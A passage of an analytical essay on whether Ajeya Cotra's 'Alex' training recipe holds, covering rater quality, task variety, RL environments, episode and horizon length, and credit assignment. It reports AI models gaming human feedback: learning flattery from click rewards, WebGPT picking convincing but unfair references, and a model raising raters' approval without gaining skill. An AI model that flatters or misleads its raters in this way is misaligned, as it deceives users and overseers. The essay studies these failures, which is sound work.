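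Training can end up favoring flattery without anyone deciding to reward it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward gives an accurate answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while a reward based on users' clicks gives them 1.0 and 1.4. If clicks make up 20% of the total reward, the accurate answer still scores higher, 1.0 to 0.84. If they make up more than about 43%, the flattering answer scores higher.

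The usual checks missed the problem. OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and a trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. The trial measured what users liked precisely, because averaging clicks from a very large number of people leaves little random noise, but the few testers who were looking for something else gave the better warning.

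OpenAI made several changes at once, so its account does not show how much the clicks contributed. The episode also fits Cotra's expectation that developers would fix the failures people notice, since OpenAI reversed this one within days.

### Specialists and AI critics

The raters of 2020–2022 were mostly generalist contractors. Of the 21 labelers who answered a survey by Stiennon and colleagues, one had a doctorate. Bai and colleagues chose crowdworkers by spot-checking their writing and did not expect them to check facts. These crowdworkers often preferred answers containing broken web links.

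As models improved, companies began to pay people with training in the subject. In January 2023 Semafor reported that OpenAI had hired about 1,000 contractors over six months, and that about 40% were programmers producing material to teach its models software engineering. In October 2025 TechCrunch reported that Mercor, a firm that recruits scientists, doctors and lawyers to help train AI models, had more than 30,000 experts on its roster. Mercor said it paid them more than $1.5 million a day. Much of this work is to write tasks and marking schemes as well as judge answers, so the spending does not measure how much human judgment goes directly into reward.

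Specialists don't obviously agree with each other more often than non-specialists do. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, OpenAI hired people with an average of 14 years' experience in their occupations to compare finished pieces of work. Two experts agreed about 71% of the time, close to the rate of Stiennon's labelers on Reddit summaries. The professional work was much harder to judge than the summaries, so expertise probably helped, and some of the disagreement may reflect reasonable differences of taste. We can't tell from an agreement rate whether the experts share a bias.

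Automated judges raise the same difficulty. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' ability to make their own choices, collected ratings of 900 responses from 468 crowdworkers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between one worker and the average of the others was 0.320. Agreement between o3, an OpenAI model, and the human average was 0.583. When the researchers looked at disagreements between the model and the crowdworkers, they tended to side with the model. A model that predicts the average opinion better than one person can is a good way to remove noise, but it will also reproduce any bias in the average.

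Some researchers instead use a model to help the person judge. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes training a model to criticise answers for OpenAI's labelers. Some of the test answers were misleading ones that were clearly wrong but would take readers a long time to refute. People who saw the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained a model to criticise code. Raters preferred its comments on naturally occurring bugs to paid human reviewers' comments 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

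How the help is presented also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers asked people to check the facts in AI answers. An AI assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too heavily when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. A rater who copies the assistant's verdict adds nothing to it, and showing only the evidence keeps the rater's judgment at least partly independent of the assistant's errors.

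Wen and colleagues point out that most research on assisting raters does not test it on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matter for Cotra's warning. A critic that finds ordinary bugs may miss those in code from a model that has learned to make its programs look correct. And if a developer trains a model on the approval of raters who use critics, training rewards the model for errors that both the critics and the raters miss. None of the experiments discussed here tested this over several rounds of training.

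### Which assumption holds, and for what work

For short texts on familiar subjects, raters in 2020–2022 were good enough to teach skill. Their judgments were noisy, with agreement of 63% to 77%, but thousands of comparisons removed most of the noise, and the models improved at summarising, following instructions and conversation. There is at least as strong evidence, some of it from the same work, that raters were too weak to ensure that honesty was always rewarded most. Nakano and colleagues found that their procedure encouraged WebGPT to pick references that labelers would find convincing, even if those references gave an unfair picture of the evidence. The labelers also struggled to spot subtle fabrications.

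Cotra's scenario needs both assumptions to hold for the same task, and Wen's experiment is a problem for it. The model exploited the raters' bias so well that their approval rose while its skill barely improved. If Magma had trained Alex only on such judgments, Alex would have become more persuasive but no better at science. Both assumptions are most likely to hold in work where raters can usually recognise a good result but not every shortcut to it, such as advice that a specialist can assess in an hour, or ordinary software that people both read and run.

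Mathematics and well-specified programming can partly escape the problem, but only by relying less on raters. Even experts have trouble ranking the options in long research projects, choices between hypotheses and questions of policy, and none of these studies trained a model on such work. Raters there would face larger biases and have fewer ways to check, so the second assumption is more likely to hold than the first, and the student's doubt about the first remains unanswered.

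## How varied did the tasks have to be?

If all of Alex's tasks were alike, Alex could score well with a few tricks, even if Magma's raters were accurate. Cotra assumed that Magma could build a curriculum so varied and demanding that no set of tricks would work on all of it. General skill would then be the easiest way to earn reward.

### Why variety should produce general skill

Cotra drew the idea from her account of pretraining, in which predicting many kinds of text very accurately requires a model to learn principles that also work in unfamiliar situations. Memorising is enough only for text as narrow as New York Times wedding announcements.

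She expected reinforcement learning (RL) on hard and varied tasks to build on this. In the appendices on Cold Takes, she argued that a model in narrow training loses little by following simple rules based on what worked before. A model that keeps facing unfamiliar situations does better by working out afresh how to score well, and the advantage of doing so grows with the share of situations that are new.

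A rough calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a model needs t units of its capacity to learn a separate trick for each kind of task. Alternatively, it can spend G units once on a general skill and then s units per kind on the details, where s is smaller than t. If there are K kinds of task, the general skill takes up less capacity when:

K > G / (t − s)

With invented values of G = 1,000, t = 5 and s = 1, the general skill takes fewer units than the tricks once there are more than 250 kinds of task. For 100 kinds, the tricks take 500 units and the general skill takes 1,100. For 1,000 kinds, the tricks take 5,000 and the general skill takes 2,000.

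The standard of work matters as well as the variety of tasks. If raters accept sloppy results, a cruder trick will do, and t might fall to 2. The model would then need more than 1,000 kinds of task before general skill took up less capacity than tricks. Network size matters too, because a network with only 800 units to spare cannot acquire the general skill however varied the tasks are. Real networks do not divide their capacity so neatly, and training may settle on tricks even where general skill would take up less of it.

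### What counts as variety

K in this formula is the number of kinds of task that need different tricks, which can be far smaller than the number of tasks. The harvest job, in which destroyed plots appear in the data as zeros, shows the difference.

| Kind of variety | How Magma could add it to the harvest job | A shortcut that might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | Ten thousand harvest files with different yields | Deleting every zero |
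| Number of fields | Rainfall records, hospital trials and company accounts | Always comparing two averages; deleting zeros now fails, because a dry day is a real zero |
| Variety of tools | The same analysis in a spreadsheet, a database and a statistics package | The same wrong method in each program |
| Range of difficulty | Files whose faults nobody has mentioned, as well as clean ones | Looking only for faults that are common in harvest files |

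Cotra's argument depends mainly on variety across fields, because different shortcuts fail in different fields. It also requires tasks hard enough that crude methods score badly. Having many tasks stops a model from memorising answers but does not force it to learn more than one method. Practice with many tools makes a model more useful, but a model could master a dozen programs and still not know whether a zero is a real measurement. Her examples of training tasks, from olympiad mathematics to business advice, vary mostly by field.

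### Language models trained on many tasks

By mid-2022, three groups had tested whether training a model on many language tasks improves it on kinds of task it was not trained on. Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google called the method instruction tuning in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). A large collaboration led by Webson, Raffel and colleagues used a much smaller model in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). Wang, Mishra and colleagues assembled the widest collection of tasks, with help from 88 contributors, in *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022).

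All three groups took data with known answers, such as film reviews that people had marked as positive or negative, and added instructions in ordinary language. They trained a pretrained model to give those answers, then tested it on types of task left out of training. Wei and colleagues applied this strictly, sorting their datasets into clusters by type and training a separate model for each test, without any data from the cluster being tested. When they tested whether a model could tell if one sentence follows from another, they also left out paraphrasing tasks, which are similar.

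| Project | Model trained | Tasks in the collection | Result on tasks left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 137 billion weights | 62 datasets in 12 clusters | Beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, with no worked examples in the request |
| Webson and colleagues | 11 billion weights | 62 datasets in 12 types, four of them left out | Matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets |
| Wang and colleagues | 11 billion weights | 1,616 tasks of 76 types, with 757 used for training in the English test | Scored 9.9 points above InstructGPT on 119 English tasks |

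GPT-3 and InstructGPT each have 175 billion weights, so the two smaller models did well for their size, but the comparisons also reflect differences in pretraining. Comparing a model with its own untuned version avoids this problem, and Webson and colleagues found gains on every dataset in their four held-out types. Their model also improved on 13 of 14 new tasks from BIG-bench, a collection built by many researchers.

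The most direct evidence on variety comes from Wei and colleagues, who trained models on one to seven clusters of tasks and tested each model on three other clusters. Average performance rose with every added cluster except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off by the seventh. This is what Cotra's argument predicts, although seven clusters is a small range.

Model size also mattered. When Wei and colleagues repeated the training at five sizes, the two largest models (68 and 137 billion weights) improved on unfamiliar tasks, while models with 8 billion weights or fewer got worse. Wei's team suggested that learning about 40 training tasks might have filled the small models' capacity, leaving no room for a general ability to follow instructions. The threshold is not universal, since Webson's model improved with only 11 billion weights. The two projects used different network designs,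 pretraining and request wording, any of which could explain the different results.

Instruction tuning did little for some tasks. Wei's tuned model beat the untuned one on only three of seven tests that involved common sense or working out what a pronoun refers to, all phrased as unfinished sentences. The researchers concluded that instruction tuning does not help when the task already matches what the model learned in pretraining.

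Wang and colleagues concluded that more varied training tasks and larger models both improved performance on unseen tasks. In a human evaluation, their model's answers were at least as good as the reference answers 77% of the time. Their main score, however, is a version of ROUGE, the word-overlap measure that had been a poor guide to raters' preferences among summaries. They found that on classification tasks it ranked models much as accuracy does. The comparison with InstructGPT also gives an advantage to their model, which was trained on academic tasks in the same format as the test.

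Together these experiments are good evidence that varied practice carries over to new kinds of language task. They are weaker evidence for Cotra's recipe, because the models learned from correct answers instead of rewards and wrote short replies. The "new" tasks also may not have been entirely new. Webson and colleagues pointed out that web pages of trivia questions and answers amount to direct training in answering questions. They checked their own model's pretraining text for the held-out tasks, but nobody could rule out that pretraining had taught related skills.

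### Agents in a world of generated games

Reinforcement learning had a poorer record of carrying skill from one task to another. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go, but it trained from scratch on each. In *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), DeepMind's researchers blamed this on a shortage of training tasks, so they wrote a program that could generate billions of them.

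*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting environment, XLand. A task combines a simulated 3D landscape, a goal for each player, and the behaviour of the other players. Goals are built from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent receives its goal and a first-person view of the world. An episode lasts 900 timesteps, or two minutes of play, and the agent earns a reward of 1 at every timestep in which its goal is met.

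Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion timesteps on 3.4 million different tasks, spread over about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. It then earned some reward on 95% of the generated test tasks, which had been kept out of training, including all those that a person could have completed. This standard was easy to meet, because a single rewarded timestep was enough. On the median task it scored 112% of a reference value that the researchers had calculated from the play of other trained agents, not human play.

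They also designed 42 test tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agent earned an average total of 585 on these. No player can earn more than 900 in an episode, so this was at least 65% of the best possible.

The choice of training tasks mattered as much as the supply. Before using a generated task, the program ran the agent and a player making random moves for ten episodes each to estimate how well they would do. It kept the task only if the agent rarely scored highly but usually beat the random player by a clear margin, and the random player did badly. Without this filter, the score that the agent reached or exceeded on 90% of test tasks fell by about 65%. Drawing tasks at random from an enormous range evidently gave the agent too many trivial or hopelessly hard ones.

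XLand comes closer to Cotra's third training stage than the language experiments do, because its agents learned by trial and reward. But its 3.4 million tasks had little of the variety her argument needs. They all had the same physics and controls and drew on the same short list of relations, and none taught office work such as handling invoices. The network also had a part built specifically for handling goals with several options.

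Varied practice also helped the agent learn new tasks faster. About 30 minutes of extra training on a new task greatly improved its performance, whereas agents that started from scratch often failed to learn the task at all. Earlier practice can therefore help even when the agent doesn't succeed at a new task right away.

Even within games, wider transfer remained difficult. *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* quotes Julian Togelius, an associate professor at NYU, on SIMA 2, a later DeepMind agent that solves problems in several virtual worlds. He called SIMA 2 an interesting result and noted that earlier attempts to train systems on multiple games had not succeeded. SIMA 2 builds on Gemini, Google's language model, so it starts with broad pretraining that the XLand agents lacked.

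### From mathematics and code to other work

Developers later used RL heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. For the recipe, it matters whether such practice also improves a model at work that nobody can check so easily. One way to measure this is:

T = (a_other − a₀) / (a_own − a₀)

Here a₀ is the model's success rate in some field before RL, a_other is its rate after RL on other fields only, and a_own is its rate after RL on that field. Suppose a model completes 40% of legal research tasks before RL, 46% after training on mathematics and code, and 70% after training on legal research itself. T is then 6/30, or 0.2, so training on other fields produced a fifth of the gain from direct training. If T rises towards 1 as training covers more fields, a developer can eventually stop adding them, but if it stays near 0.2, each field needs its own training.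 Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison for language tasks when they trained a model directly on the test tasks' labelled data to estimate an upper bound on the score of a model without such training.

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, claimed that models already carry over skill from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones to a substantial degree. He said that Anthropic had seen steady gains from longer RL on a wide variety of tasks, with performance rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time. He described no experiment that isolated transfer, though, and steady gains on practised tasks raise a_own but don't measure a_other. He also has an interest in the answer because his company sells these models.

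Amodei still had some doubt about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that models would master all the verifiable tasks but generalise to only some of the others. Much of the research that Alex was supposed to do is also hard to verify.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, was less impressed by the gains from RL. He pointed out that researchers had published a reliable trend linking pretraining to performance over many orders of magnitude of computation, but none for RL on checkable tasks. He cited an estimate by Toby Ord, pieced together from published charts of OpenAI's reasoning models, that RL computation might have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement between two generations of GPT. The estimate relies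 on a few public data points and doesn't address how well the gains transfer to other tasks. If RL needs that much computation, though, a developer can hardly repeat it for every field.

Rising benchmark scores do not show how varied the tasks had to be either. Beren Millidge, whom Patel quoted, attributed part of the improvement to billions of dollars spent on doctors, scientists and other experts who write questions and model answers for exactly the abilities the benchmarks test. If a company has bought legal training tasks, outsiders cannot tell from a better legal score whether any skill transferred from mathematics.

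A good test could follow Wei's experiment with one to seven clusters. A developer would take one pretrained model, train copies of it with RL on one field, two fields and so on, using the same total computation for each, and test them all on fields that none had been trained on. Training another copy directly on the test fields would give a_own. Neither Amodei nor Patel cited such a result in their exchange, so both argued largely from analogy and from what companies were spending.

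### The trade in RL environments

An RL environment combines a task, the tools to do it and a way of scoring the result, so that a model can practise many times. An environment for the harvest job might contain a virtual computer with the team's request, the data file and some statistics software. Its builder would generate the yields from a formula, so that the scoring program can compare the model's answer with the true effect of the fertiliser. The computer would reset after each attempt.

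The builder can produce thousands of versions with almost no extra work by changing the number of plots, the size of the effect and the position of the zeros. This adds many tasks but little variety. Variety requires environments for other fields, and someone who knows each field has to decide what good work in it looks like.

By late 2025 this had become a business. Patel described a supply chain of companies building environments that teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. AI developers buy these environments, and some also build their own, as Amodei indicated Anthropic does. Labelbox, one of the sellers, advertised on Patel's podcast, offering realistic tasks from a network of subject experts and software that continually adjusts the difficulty to suit the model, much as XLand's filter did.

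The sums are hard to estimate. Millidge's "billions of dollars" covers expert-written questions and answers as well as environments, and he gave no breakdown. Mercor pays its experts about $550 million a year, based on the daily rate it gave in October 2025. Several firms of that size would together pay billions, though not all of that money would go into environments.

Cotra's caveat that suitable tasks might be impossible to produce seems less serious for office software than for research. A task builder can score a spreadsheet against a known answer, but at the frontier of a scientific field nobody knows which of two hypotheses is right, so nobody can score a model's choice between them. Tasks based on past discoveries have known answers, but a model may remember those from pretraining.

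### The dispute over training skills one by one

Patel drew a wider conclusion from the trade on 2 December 2025, writing that the effort to build skills into models is hard to reconcile with the belief that human-like AI is close, because the effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and such AI is not imminent if they won't. He noted that people don't practise using every piece of software they might one day need.

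He gave the example of a biologist who had recently spent time deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that image classification is a standard problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel answered that each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and that a worker faces a hundred such small tasks every day. A separate training run for each one would cost more than it saved, he argued, and human workers are valuable because they learn such tasks from a brief explanation or from experience.

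Millidge compared the industry's approach with the expert systems of earlier decades, whose builders paid specialists to turn their reasoning into programmed rules. Now companies pay specialists for examples of their reasoning and train models on them. He saw the need for this effort as a sign that models still lacked the central ability to learn, and moved his own forecast slightly later.

In the February interview, Amodei replied that Anthropic does not build environments to cover every skill. He compared RL with pretraining before and after GPT-2. GPT-1 had learned from a narrow range of literary text, largely fan fiction as he remembered it, and had not generalised well to other writing. GPT-2 had learned from a broad range of web pages and began to do things nobody had trained it for. For example, it could continue a list of house sizes and prices, in effect fitting a rough line to the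 data. He thought RL was going through the same change, having moved from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks.

Amodei's analogy shows that broad training can produce general ability, but it doesn't account for the cost of varied tasks. GPT-2 learned from varied text that people had already written and put on the web. No similar supply of millions of varied, scored work tasks exists, so developers have to pay for each new kind. The language experiments of 2021 and 2022 support Amodei to the extent that training on seven clusters of tasks helped with three others, but those clusters were also cheap because the datasets already existed.

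A reader of Patel's essay similarly suggested that training in enough varied environments might teach models to act independently, much as pretraining gave them common sense. Such a model might learn an unfamiliar job within one long session by keeping notes for itself. Amodei likewise thought that models adapt well to whatever fits within their context, the recent input they can draw on. On this view, developers would need to train skills one by one only until they had a model that could learn new skills without such training.

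The reader also argued that a company's models could learn as a group even if each one learned slowly. Tens of thousands of copies could collect experience, identify the skills they lacked, build environments for practising those skills and train in them. They might need a thousand times as much practice as a person and still master a new job sooner. The reader conceded that this would fail for skills that nobody can practise a thousand times, such as winning a war.

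Patel also inferred from companies' purchases that they expect their models to generalise poorly. Companies train models to make consultants' slides, which have nothing to do with automating AI research. But a company could expect strong transfer and still buy slide-making environments. If training on other tasks raised a model's score on slides from 40% to 64%, and direct training would raise it to 70%, T would be 0.8, and customers who want good slides might still pay for the last six points. The purchases are evidence against near-perfect transfer, but they are consistent with a wide range of lower values of T.

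Some people who expect rapid progress say patchy training only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which would then discover a better way to learn. Patel found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. The reader thought such a researcher would only need to speed up ordinary work. If a model could write nearly all the code and analyse experiments well, the 5 to 15 years that might remain could shrink to one to three.

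*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on LessWrong, defends the companies on the grounds that RL with more data clearly works and learning on the fly does not. That explains their spending, but the recipe's forecast depends on how well the trained skills transfer to other tasks. Alex has to do research that no trainer can do first, so nobody can write practice tasks for it and there is no a_own to measure. In accounting or slide-making, a developer could make up for weak transfer by adding environments. For frontier science, transfer from other tasks would have to supply nearly all the skill until Magma could train Alex on the results of its own research.

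## How long were the episodes expected to be?

Cotra imagined Alex practising whole research projects, from an odd result to a finished paper, each in a single episode. In the appendices on Cold Takes, she wrote that such an episode could take "many millions of timesteps", but she did not convert this into working time.

How much working time an episode covers depends on how fast Alex acts. At one action per second, 5 million timesteps last about 1,390 hours, or 35 forty-hour weeks, a plausible length for a research project. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, an earlier report on the computing power that transformative AI would need, Cotra (2020) used people's typing, reading and reaction speeds to estimate how often a model working at human speed would have to run its network. Her estimates ranged from once every ten seconds to ten times a second. The same episode covers about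 three and a half weeks of work at ten actions a second, and more than six years at one action every ten seconds.

A model can work faster than a human during training. Cotra expected that training on very long tasks would require thousands of runs of the network per second, because it would otherwise take too long. At a thousand runs per second, 5 million timesteps take 83 minutes. Running the network faster shortens reading, calculating and writing, but a fertiliser trial still takes a season.

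Magma might also break long episodes into shorter ones. In the fertiliser project, Alex could design the trial in one episode, analyse the yields in a second and write the paper in a third. Each episode would need its own score, and a rater would have to score the design before anyone knew whether the trial had given a clear answer. Shorter episodes bring quicker feedback, but the scores depend more on the rater's ability to predict what will work.

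### Discounting over millions of steps

In an episode this long, the discount factor γ determines how much the final result counts. A reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ, so when γ is close to 1, its value halves about every 0.69/(1 − γ) steps.

| γ | Steps until a reward loses half its value | Working time at one action per second | Share left after 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | About a minute | Effectively zero |
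| 0.9999 | 6,900 | 1.9 hours | About e⁻¹⁰⁰, also effectively zero |
| 0.999999 | 693,000 | 193 hours, or nearly five weeks | 37% |
| 1 | Never | No limit | 100% |

Christiano and colleagues used a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 for their Atari agents. At that value, Alex would learn almost nothing from rewards more than a few minutes away. Even 0.999999 is too low for the 35-week project, because a reward 5 million steps away keeps only 0.7% of its value. Keeping 37% would require a γ of 0.9999998.

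If Magma set γ to 1, the published paper would count in full at the moment Alex first noticed the odd result. But training would still have to identify which of the 5 million actions had helped produce a good paper.

### Effective horizon length

Cotra's 2020 report used a separate measure, effective horizon length, for how slowly feedback arrives. It is the average amount of data a model must process before its trainers can tell, with a given confidence, whether a small change to its weights made it better or worse. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, quotes her definition and calls her report the earliest discussion of horizons that its writers know of.

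Cotra measured horizon length in "subjective seconds". One subjective second is the amount of processing a model does on work that would take a person one second. Pretraining has a very short horizon because each prediction can be checked immediately against the next word. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, so if every token gives one usable signal, it received about 300 billion signals. If a task gave a signal only after 2,048 tokens, the most GPT-3 could take in at once, the same amount of data would give about 146 million.

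The effective horizon can be much shorter than the task. One of Cotra's examples was a model that answers customer service calls, trained first on transcripts and then on people's ratings. The horizon might be as long as a call, which lasts a few minutes, but she thought it was probably much shorter, because much of the training would go into producing sensible English, where feedback comes after about one token, and because the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said.

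She estimated the total computation for training with this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

FLOP are floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. F is the number of FLOP the model uses per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length, and P is the number of weights. KP^α is the number of horizons' worth of data that a model with P weights needs, where K and α are constants estimated from experiments. Doubling H alone doubles the training computation.

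Cotra's central estimate for F was about 10¹⁶. A reader in the discussion of *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, an essay on this formula, recalled her overall median as 10³⁵ FLOP and split it into 10¹⁶ for F, roughly 10⁵ for H and 10¹⁴ for the number of horizons. If F and the number of horizons stay fixed, making H ten times larger makes the total ten times larger.

| Effective horizon length | Subjective seconds | Training FLOP |
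|---|---|---|
| One second | 1 | 10³⁰ |
| 17 minutes | 10³ | 10³³ |
| 28 hours | 10⁵ | 10³⁵ |
| The 35-week project, if it gives only one signal | 5 × 10⁶ | 5 × 10³⁶ |
| One year | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10³⁷ |

In 2020, H was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She thought it was plausible for H to have any value from one subjective second to several years, and her median estimate of the training computation ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP depending on H. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, summarises her three main cases as about 10³² FLOP for a short horizon, 10³⁴ for a medium one and 10³⁷ for a long one.

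She took long horizons seriously particularly because of the ability to learn new skills quickly. Her best guess was that a model would acquire this ability by practising on many tasks, each of which required it to master something unfamiliar within the episode, such as a hard video game or a new kind of mathematics. Each attempt would then be a single data point and last about as long as a person takes to learn the skill. She also noted that natural selection may have shaped some human abilities over generations lasting many years, so reproducing them might require similarly slow feedback.

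A long horizon delays a forecast less if computing power grows quickly. The short and long cases differ by a factor of about 100,000. If the effective computing power of the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, closing that gap takes a little over eight years, and if it grows tenfold, five. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the 2020 report, relays a finding that Cotra had underestimated the annual growth of effective computing power. Long horizons would therefore cause a shorter delay than it seemed in 2020, though still one of several years.

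The formula may also exaggerate the effect of long tasks. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* points out that developers can do most of the training on short tasks and use only a little data from long ones, by transferring skills or making the tasks gradually longer. Putting the length of the final task into the formula would then overestimate the computation needed. The essay suggests that the formula may still hold for direct training, in which a model practises the long task from the start without transfer or extra rewards along the way.

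### The revision of August 2022

Cotra published her story about Alex in July 2022. In August she raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and argued that the first transformative models might need only short-horizon training. The first reason she listed for the increase was that such a model would have to do less than she had previously assumed.

She had previously assumed that a transformative model would have to do almost everything remote workers do, especially in science. Now she thought it would be enough to automate most machine-learning research and engineering. If people would take ten years to build an AI scientist, and AI systems doing this work made the field ten times as fast, it would take about one year. So a model could have a transformative effect without being able to do biology or chemistry.

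She thought machine learning was unusually easy to automate with short-horizon training. Developers have a huge supply of code from public sites and their own projects, and could record their engineers at work. Most of the reasoning behind a program is also visible in the program, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation that led to it. Models could therefore learn a lot by predicting code, with quick feedback. She gave more weight to the possibility that training would take about as much computation as enlarging a language model to roughly the scale of the brain, with reinforcement learning needing far less data than pretraining.

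Cotra had not found an efficient way to train models to learn new skills, and had seen little evidence of one in the previous two years. She thought models would eventually learn quickly, but that coding models trained on short tasks would probably speed up AI research first.

Readers objected to both steps of the argument. One pointed out that computing power already limited many AI experiments, so the experiments would take just as long even if AI replaced all the researchers. Another accepted that models could find many small improvements to network designs and training algorithms by trial and error, but doubted that these would be enough to get from automated AI research to automated science. If either objection is right, the short route is slower than Cotra suggested, and long training would still be needed.

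### Millions of timesteps or a few seconds?

In the July essay, Alex practises in episodes of millions of timesteps, while the August revision allows a horizon of about a second. The horizons differ partly because Alex has to carry out research in any field from start to finish, whereas the August models only have to speed up the work of AI developers. Cotra also wrote that Alex might radically change the world by first building more powerful and specialised AI systems. The August argument extends this to an earlier stage, in which short-horizon coding models help people build something like Alex.

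The two pieces also use different measures, episode length and effective horizon. A 5-million-step episode can have a short effective horizon if useful feedback arrives throughout. If a program checks Alex's work every thousand steps and the checks are good, Alex can learn from each one without waiting for the paper. In the fertiliser project, a program could check whether the analysis program runs, but not whether the team picked a question worth asking.

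Developers could also give a model most of its skill through prediction and short tasks, then train it on comparatively few complete projects. Cotra's August remark that reinforcement learning might need far less data than pretraining is consistent with this approach. Trainers can also account for events that happen after a short episode by revising its reward later.

These adjustments do not fully resolve the tension with Cotra's assumption that Alex would be good at long-range planning. If short-horizon training is enough for AI research but does not teach planning over months, the first transformative models would be less like Alex than Cotra supposed in the July essay.

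### Less to learn from each hour of computing

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated how little a model can learn from long episodes. He compared the information available per token in pretraining with that in reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

In pretraining, each token can give the model at most about 16 bits of information, the amount needed to pick one token out of GPT-4's 100,000 or so. Once the model predicts text well, the next token gives it only about 3 bits. Ord checked this figure against GPT-4's size. A trillion weights can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and the model trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which gives 3 bits of storage per token.

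A task that the model either passes or fails gives at most one bit per episode. If the model's chance of success is p, the average information in the result is:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail result provides an average of 1 bit of information at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 90%, and 0.08 bits at 99%, because the model learns little from an expected result. Ord noted that this may be a problem for developers who want reliability above 99%, since reaching it might require training on tasks the model can already do.

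The episode's length determines how many tokens the model uses to get that bit. Ord wrote that major laboratories don't usually publish episode lengths, so he worked from what is known about DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its chains of reasoning were up to 32,000 tokens long. On problems from a mathematics competition, its first version used about 12,000 tokens per problem and its May 2025 version used about 23,000.

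Ord took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable minimum episode length for training on long chains of reasoning. At that length, the model learns less than 0.0001 bits per token. For longer jobs, such as software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, he guessed that an episode would be about a million output tokens. The model would then learn less than one bit from the whole episode, compared with about 3 million bits from a million tokens of pretraining.

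These are upper limits, and Ord listed reasons why the gap may matter less than it appears. The model may not absorb all the information in either case. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of the internet has little value. Trainers can also give partial scores, although he doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them.

Human judgment has some advantage here, because a rater can comment on many separate points. A rater who answers 20 independent yes-or-no questions about a report gives up to 20 bits of information instead of one. But if the report took a million tokens to produce, that is only 0.00002 bits per token. Cotra's mixture of human and automatic scoring reduces the problem Ord described but does not remove it.

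In a companion paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published benchmark results for its reasoning models to show that developers typically need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much computation when the model answers. Most further gains would therefore require models to write much longer chains of reasoning, which also makes them more expensive to use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. Ord's ratio is therefore a rough early estimate, though his reasoning about bits does not depend on it.

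### Which action deserves the credit?

Even a reward that counts in full at every timestep does not identify which actions earned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. If Alex's paper turns out well, a simple form of reinforcement learning makes every action in the episode slightly more likely, including a careless one in week three that happened to do no harm. The useful actions stand out only over many episodes, because they appear more often in the successful ones.

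As a simplified example, suppose an episode contains T important decisions, each of which independently adds one point to the final score or subtracts one. The effect of any one decision is obscured by noise from the others, which is about √T points, or 10 points for 100 decisions and 100 points for 10,000. Averaging over n episodes divides this noise by √n, so judging one decision takes about 100 times as many episodes in the longer task. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* likewise notes that the noise in the estimated weight changes grows with the horizon, and that reducing it takes proportionally more samples.

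Alex's running prediction of the final reward helps with this, because training can use each change in the prediction as an early reward. Suppose Alex expects a final score of 0.4 before it looks through the yield data and 0.6 after it finds that the zeros stand for lost crops. That step earns a credit of 0.2 immediately, weeks before anyone reads the paper. But the predictions have to be good, and Alex learns to make them from the same few final scores. Until it has finished some projects, it has little basis for predicting how one will turn out.

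### Rater hours

Long episodes also take far longer to judge than Christiano's short clips or WebGPT's answers. Judging research takes longer if raters look at how Alex produced the paper as well as reading it.

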